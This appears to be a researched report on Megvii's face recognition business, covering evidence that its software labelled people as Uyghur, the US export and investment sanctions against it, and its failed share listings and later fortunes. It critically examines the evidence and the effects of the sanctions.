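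The Chinese government said in March 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Human Rights Watch points out that Chinese law defines terrorism very broadly. The figure also doesn't separate out arrests that involved face recognition.

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use with the IJOP, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered it. In May 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that the app used Face++ to check whether a person's face matched their identity photo, or whether the photos on two documents matched. Megvii denied any relationship with the IJOP. Later that month Megvii told Human Rights Watch that, according to its access logs, nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the code. According to Human Rights Watch's *Corrections*, the organization then confirmed that the Face++ code was in the app's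 login function and did not work, and amended the report.

How the code got into the app "remains a mystery", according to FinanceAsia's *Megvii's IPO raises question*. A programmer could have added it without Megvii's knowledge, since any developer who registers can use Face++, although its terms allow only civilian uses. The app is therefore poor evidence that Megvii supplied the IJOP, but it does not rule this out, because Human Rights Watch examined only one version, from November 2017, and had no access to the central system. The app contained a working design for matching faces to identity photos, but the corrected report does not name the design's supplier.

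### Software that labels people as Uyghur

In April 2019, The New York Times reported that the Chinese authorities were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs by their appearance and record their movements. According to IPVM, the newspaper named Megvii among the companies offering such software.

This function is called ethnicity classification. Like gender classification, it assigns a face to a group without comparing it with any other face, so it needs no watchlist. Healy (2021), who works for IPVM, submitted the report *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. Healy argues that ethnicity classification takes a separate and costly development effort, and estimates that developers need thousands of labelled Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of work. The estimate may be too high for a company that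 already has good face embeddings, since it could use them to train a small classifier with fewer examples. Even so, someone has to collect faces and label them by ethnicity, so a company is unlikely to build the function by accident.

Chinese police asked suppliers for software that recognises ethnicity. In 2017 IPVM found a draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security that included recognising people as "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur". The ministry never published that draft, but another standard from the same year included "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming any group. The standards officially only recommend these functions, though one distributor of the documents advised treating them as mandatory.

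Healy also found public tenders for software to identify Uyghurs in Yulin, Suqian and Gansu province, all outside Xinjiang. Where few people are Uyghur, most alerts could easily be wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 people who pass a camera are Uyghur and the software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would flag 95 Uyghurs and 4,995 other people. The 95 correct alerts would also be objectionable, because ethnicity would be the police's only ground for suspicion.

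### The Huawei test and the patent application

The strongest evidence against Megvii is a Huawei test report dated 8 January 2018, which IPVM found on Huawei's website and published in December 2020. Huawei provided the cameras, servers and cloud platform for the test, and Megvii provided the face recognition software. The report lists dozens of basic functions of the software that Huawei checked, including a "Uyghur alert", which is marked as passed. The software also passed a separate test for determining ethnicity.

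Huawei deleted the document after IPVM asked about it. The company did not dispute that the document was genuine, but said this was only a test and that nobody had used the system in the real world. IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain, and published no answer from Huawei. Huawei later said that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, and that it was investigating. China's Foreign Ministry called IPVM's report "purely slander" and said that the country's use of face recognition did not target any ethnic group.

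Megvii told IPVM, "Our solutions are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups," but would not comment on the record about the document. The statement is hard to reconcile with the test results, because a Uyghur alert has to label people by ethnicity. The report is good evidence that Megvii's software had this function in January 2018 and ran on Huawei's equipment, but it does not mention any place where police used the function. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face recognition product and mentioned a joint compatibility test, but IPVM could not establish whether this was the same test or whether the product included the alert.

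The US State Department later mentioned the "Uyghur alarm" in a human rights report. The report relied on the press coverage from December 2020, so it is not independent confirmation.

In June 2019, a year and a half after the Huawei test, Megvii filed a patent application for a face recognition system that classified people by ethnicity. Its categories were Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur and unknown, according to Healy, and the system could connect directly to face recognition that the police had already built. Companies often apply for patents on things they never sell, so the application alone would be weak evidence of a product. But together with the test, the application makes the Uyghur alert harder to dismiss as a one-off experiment. It also contradicts Megvii's later claim that it did not design its products to label ethnic groups.

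There is also evidence of where police installed equipment from some of Megvii's larger competitors. Healy describes a Hikvision contract in Xinjiang's Moyu County that required face recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques, and puts Dahua's contracts in the region at nearly $1 billion. For Megvii, Healy cites the Huawei test and the patent applications, but no contract or location in Xinjiang. Megvii may have sold nothing there, or integrators may have sold its software under their own names.

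## The 2019 US sanction and its effects

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, sanctioned Megvii in October 2019. The United States did not publish evidence of a contract in Xinjiang when it did so. The sanction restricts what others may supply to Megvii, but it does not freeze the company's assets or forbid anyone to buy its software.

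### The rule of 9 October 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese organisations to the list. Twenty are police bodies in Xinjiang: the regional Public Security Bureau, 18 local bureaus under it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight are companies: Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu, Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek, Meiya Pico and Yixin.

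A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so in future. This standard is much lower than proof in a criminal court. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

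The committee found that the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy and that the companies were "enabling" them. It linked all 28 organizations to human rights abuses in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

The rule does not give separate reasons for listing each company. Megvii's entry contains only its name, two versions of its Beijing address and the licence terms. The entries for Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin include addresses in Xinjiang, while those for Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and iFlytek do not. A company can sell software in a region without an office there, so the addresses are only weak evidence of which companies were most active in Xinjiang.

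The committee may have had good evidence against Megvii, but outsiders cannot check it. The public evidence at the time was thin. Human Rights Watch had already corrected its report on the police app, and IPVM did not publish Huawei's test of the "Uyghur alert" until December 2020.

### What the listing restricts

One example of how the restriction works is graphics processors, which carry out many multiplications at once and are therefore well suited to training and running neural networks. Huawei's 2018 test of Megvii's software ran on chips from the American company Nvidia.

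Since October 2019, anyone who wants to supply Megvii with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules has needed a licence. For most products, including graphics processors, BIS presumes it will refuse. It considers a few types of product case by case, mainly equipment that protects against chemical or biological agents. Hogan Lovells' *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019) gives latex gloves and surgical masks as examples.

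The licence requirement applies whether Megvii is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. It also covers transfers within China, so a Beijing dealer that already has a covered chip in stock cannot lawfully sell it to Megvii without a US licence.

However, US export rules do not cover every product with an American brand. In 2019 they generally covered a product made abroad and shipped to China only if controlled American content made up more than 25% of its value, or if it was made directly from certain controlled technology. Manufacturers in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so whether a chip needed a licence could depend on its content and shipping route. Intel and Micron resumed some sales to Huawei in mid-2019, weeks after BIS listed it, because they concluded the rules did not cover those products.

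The United States narrowed this gap in October 2022. It extended its rules to many more foreign-made chips sold to certain listed Chinese organisations, including Megvii, and began requiring licences to send the most powerful chips to anyone in China.

The listing leaves Megvii free to sell its own software in China, where it earned nearly all of its revenue. It also did little to stop police outside Xinjiang from using that software. A police force in another province could buy servers with Nvidia chips from an unlisted dealer and install Megvii's software on them. Under the 2019 rule, this probably needed no licence as long as Megvii took no part in the hardware purchase. The arrangement was also ordinary business, since Megvii usually sold through integrators.

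Chinese companies could often also rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing any chips. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule applies whether or not a company is on the Entity List.

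### How Megvii and China responded

Megvii said in October 2019 that there were no grounds for the listing. It said about 1% of its revenue had come from Xinjiang in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019.

One percent of the 2018 revenue in Megvii's Hong Kong prospectus would be about 14 million yuan. Megvii therefore acknowledged some business in Xinjiang in the year of the Huawei test, but it did not name the customers or say what they had bought. The figure may also leave out software that an integrator elsewhere in China bought from Megvii and later installed in Xinjiang.

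China's Foreign Ministry denied that there was any human rights problem in Xinjiang. It told the United States to withdraw the decision and stop interfering in China's internal affairs.

### The Hong Kong listing

On 25 August 2019, six weeks before the sanction, Megvii had applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. A listing would have raised money and given its early investors a way to sell. These investors included Ant Financial, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, and the latest funding round, in May 2019, had valued the company at $4 billion, as AVCJ reported.

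After the sanction, Goldman Sachs, one of the banks arranging Megvii's Hong Kong share sale, said it was reviewing its involvement. Applications to the exchange expire after six months, with a possible three-month extension. Megvii's application reached the six-month limit in February 2020. By late July the extension period had also passed and Megvii had not reapplied, according to Yicai Global's *AI Firm Megvii Has Not Ruled Out Hong Kong IPO*.

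Yin Qi told Yicai Global that Megvii was in no hurry to list and wanted an exchange that would give it a stable share price. EqualOcean reported that Yin had put the listing on hold because the company's cash flow was sound. Any chief executive would want to give this kind of explanation after a failed listing, and it does not account for Megvii's decision to apply less than a year earlier.

Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) attributes the collapse of Megvii's plan to list in Hong Kong to the sanction. The timing supports this. Large Chinese technology companies could still raise money in Hong Kong despite months of protests, as Alibaba did in November 2019, when it raised more than $11 billion. The sanction was probably the main reason Megvii's application failed, because it created a legal and reputational risk for banks and foreign investors just when Megvii needed them.

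### The Treasury's investment ban

On 16 December 2021 the US Treasury added Megvii and seven other Chinese companies to a separate list. Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on this list, or funds and derivatives designed to give exposure to those securities. Megvii had no publicly traded shares, so the ban had little immediate effect, but it would have excluded American investors from any future stock market listing.

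The U.S. Department of the Treasury gave more specific reasons than BIS had. According to the department's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021), Megvii's Beijing subsidiary had developed customised software to surveil ethnic minorities. One program could recognise people as Uyghur and automatically alert the authorities. The Treasury also said Megvii had exported face recognition software to countries including Thailand and Pakistan.

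The Treasury's description of the alarm closely matches the Huawei test report, which had been public for a year. The Treasury did not cite its evidence, so its statement may rest on that report and should not count as independent confirmation. Megvii said it "strongly opposes" the ban and called the allegations "ungrounded", according to the South China Morning Post's *US sanctions DJI and AI firms including Megvii*.

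### The Shanghai application

In 2021 Megvii applied to list on Shanghai's Star Market, an exchange for technology companies. Its parent company is in the Cayman Islands and controls the Chinese business through contracts instead of owning its shares. Chinese companies have often used this arrangement, called a variable interest entity (VIE), to raise money abroad, but it was unusual on a mainland exchange. The Shanghai exchange's listing committee approved Megvii's application that September. The South China Morning Post's *Nod for VIE-structured Chinese AI developer Megvii to list* described the approval as a sign that Beijing wanted such companies to list at home.

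After the committee's approval, companies still have to register the share sale with China's securities regulator, and Megvii never completed this stage. It withdrew the application in November 2024, more than three years after the approval, according to Caixin.

The American sanctions do not explain this delay well, because sanctioned companies could still sell shares, mainly to Chinese investors. Megvii's rival CloudWalk was on both the Entity List and the Treasury's list when it went public on the Star Market in May 2022. SenseTime was also on both lists when it went public in Hong Kong in December 2021, although the Treasury's ban made it postpone the sale by a few weeks.

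Megvii's losses probably mattered more than the sanction. According to Sun (2024), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, the company lost 2.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2020, and its accumulated losses passed 14.6 billion yuan. Megvii attributed the losses to research spending and to the way it accounted for its investors' preferred shares. Accounting rules can treat such shares as a debt that grows with the company's value. If the shares rise from 10 billion to 15 billion yuan, the company records a loss of 5 billion, although it has paid out no cash.

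The losses therefore overstate how much cash Megvii was using up, though it did spend heavily on research. Listing also became harder for unprofitable companies while Megvii waited. China's securities regulator slowed the pace of new listings in August 2023 and tightened the requirements in 2024, when hundreds of companies withdrew their applications.

### MegEngine

In March 2020, five months after the sanction, Megvii released MegEngine, its own deep learning framework, as free open-source software. A framework gives programmers tools for building and training neural networks. It computes how to adjust a network's weights and divides the work among the available processors. The most popular frameworks, Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, were American.

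Megvii started work on MegEngine in 2014, five years before the sanction, and had used it internally for years. The sanction did not cut Megvii off from the American frameworks, because both were open source and US export rules generally do not apply to software that anyone can download freely.

The sanction may have affected when Megvii released MegEngine or how the company promoted it, since Chinese companies had become more worried about depending on American technology. Huawei open-sourced its own framework, MindSpore, the same month. But these frameworks didn't replace American chips, and MegEngine's users still commonly ran it on Nvidia's graphics processors.

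### Revenue before and after the sanction

Megvii's revenue kept growing after 2019, but much more slowly. It rose from 854 million yuan in 2018 to 1,260 million in 2019 and 1,391 million in 2020, so annual growth fell from 48% to 10%. These are the figures in Sun's article divided by ten, because its 2018 figure of 8.54 billion yuan is ten times the amount implied by Megvii's Shanghai prospectus.

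The lower Shanghai figures are not comparable with those in the Hong Kong prospectus, which gave revenue of 949 million yuan for the first half of 2019 alone. Subtracting that amount from the Shanghai total for 2019 would therefore wrongly suggest that sales collapsed in the second half of the year, just as the sanction began.

The sanction probably explains only part of the slowdown in 2020. It restricted Megvii's supplies rather than its sales, and nearly all of its customers were in China. More expensive or scarcer chips could have delayed some projects, but Covid-19 also disrupted business there that year. Megvii depended heavily on City IoT, where it competed with SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk, and with Hikvision and Dahua, which made their own cameras. Several of these rivals were under the same sanction, so it gave them no clear advantage over Megvii.

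The sanction also did not stop Megvii from developing accurate software. Its algorithms were still near the top of NIST's 1:1 test in March 2024. Face recognition networks need far less computing power than large language models, so chip restrictions harm a face recognition company less than a company that develops language models.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, image recognition companies lost much of their appeal to investors and engineers, who turned to language models. Caixin describes high staff turnover at Megvii and key co-founders leaving. Some Megvii staff moved to StepFun, a language model company founded in April 2023. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in November 2026 that StepFun's core algorithm team had come mainly from Megvii, and that Yin had helped plan StepFun's strategy from the start.

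### Megvii and Yin Qi in 2026

Megvii still operates as a private company and offers Face++ and FaceID. Yin stepped down in late 2024, according to Caixin. A June profile by Tech Buzz China (2026) still calls Yin chairman, but this is probably out of date.

Yin has since moved into cars and language models. In November 2024 Yin became chairman of Lifan Technology, a vehicle company linked to the carmaker Geely. Lifan is now called Qianli Technology and develops driving systems. In January 2026 Yin became chairman of StepFun, as it completed a funding round of more than 5 billion yuan. StepFun supplies models to phone makers including Oppo and Honor, and in October it launched its own phone for 3,999 yuan. Both companies are now trying to list in Hong Kong, where Megvii failed to list. Qianli's 2026 draft prospectus names Yin as an authorised representative.

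The sanctions on Megvii remain in place. In March 2026 OpenSanctions, a database of government sanctions lists, showed the company on the Entity List, the Treasury's list and a US Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. In July SpyLedger, a database of surveillance companies, still showed the Entity List entry as active.

Megvii's listing does not automatically cover its legally separate subsidiaries, although Hogan Lovells warned exporters to check that such a company was not acting as a front. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to companies that listed organisations own by 50% or more. It suspended the change that November as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of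 Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). If BIS lets the suspension end, suppliers will need a licence to send covered products to any subsidiary in which Megvii holds at least half the shares. Yin's role at StepFun and Qianli would not by itself bring those companies under the rule, which depends on ownership by listed organisations.
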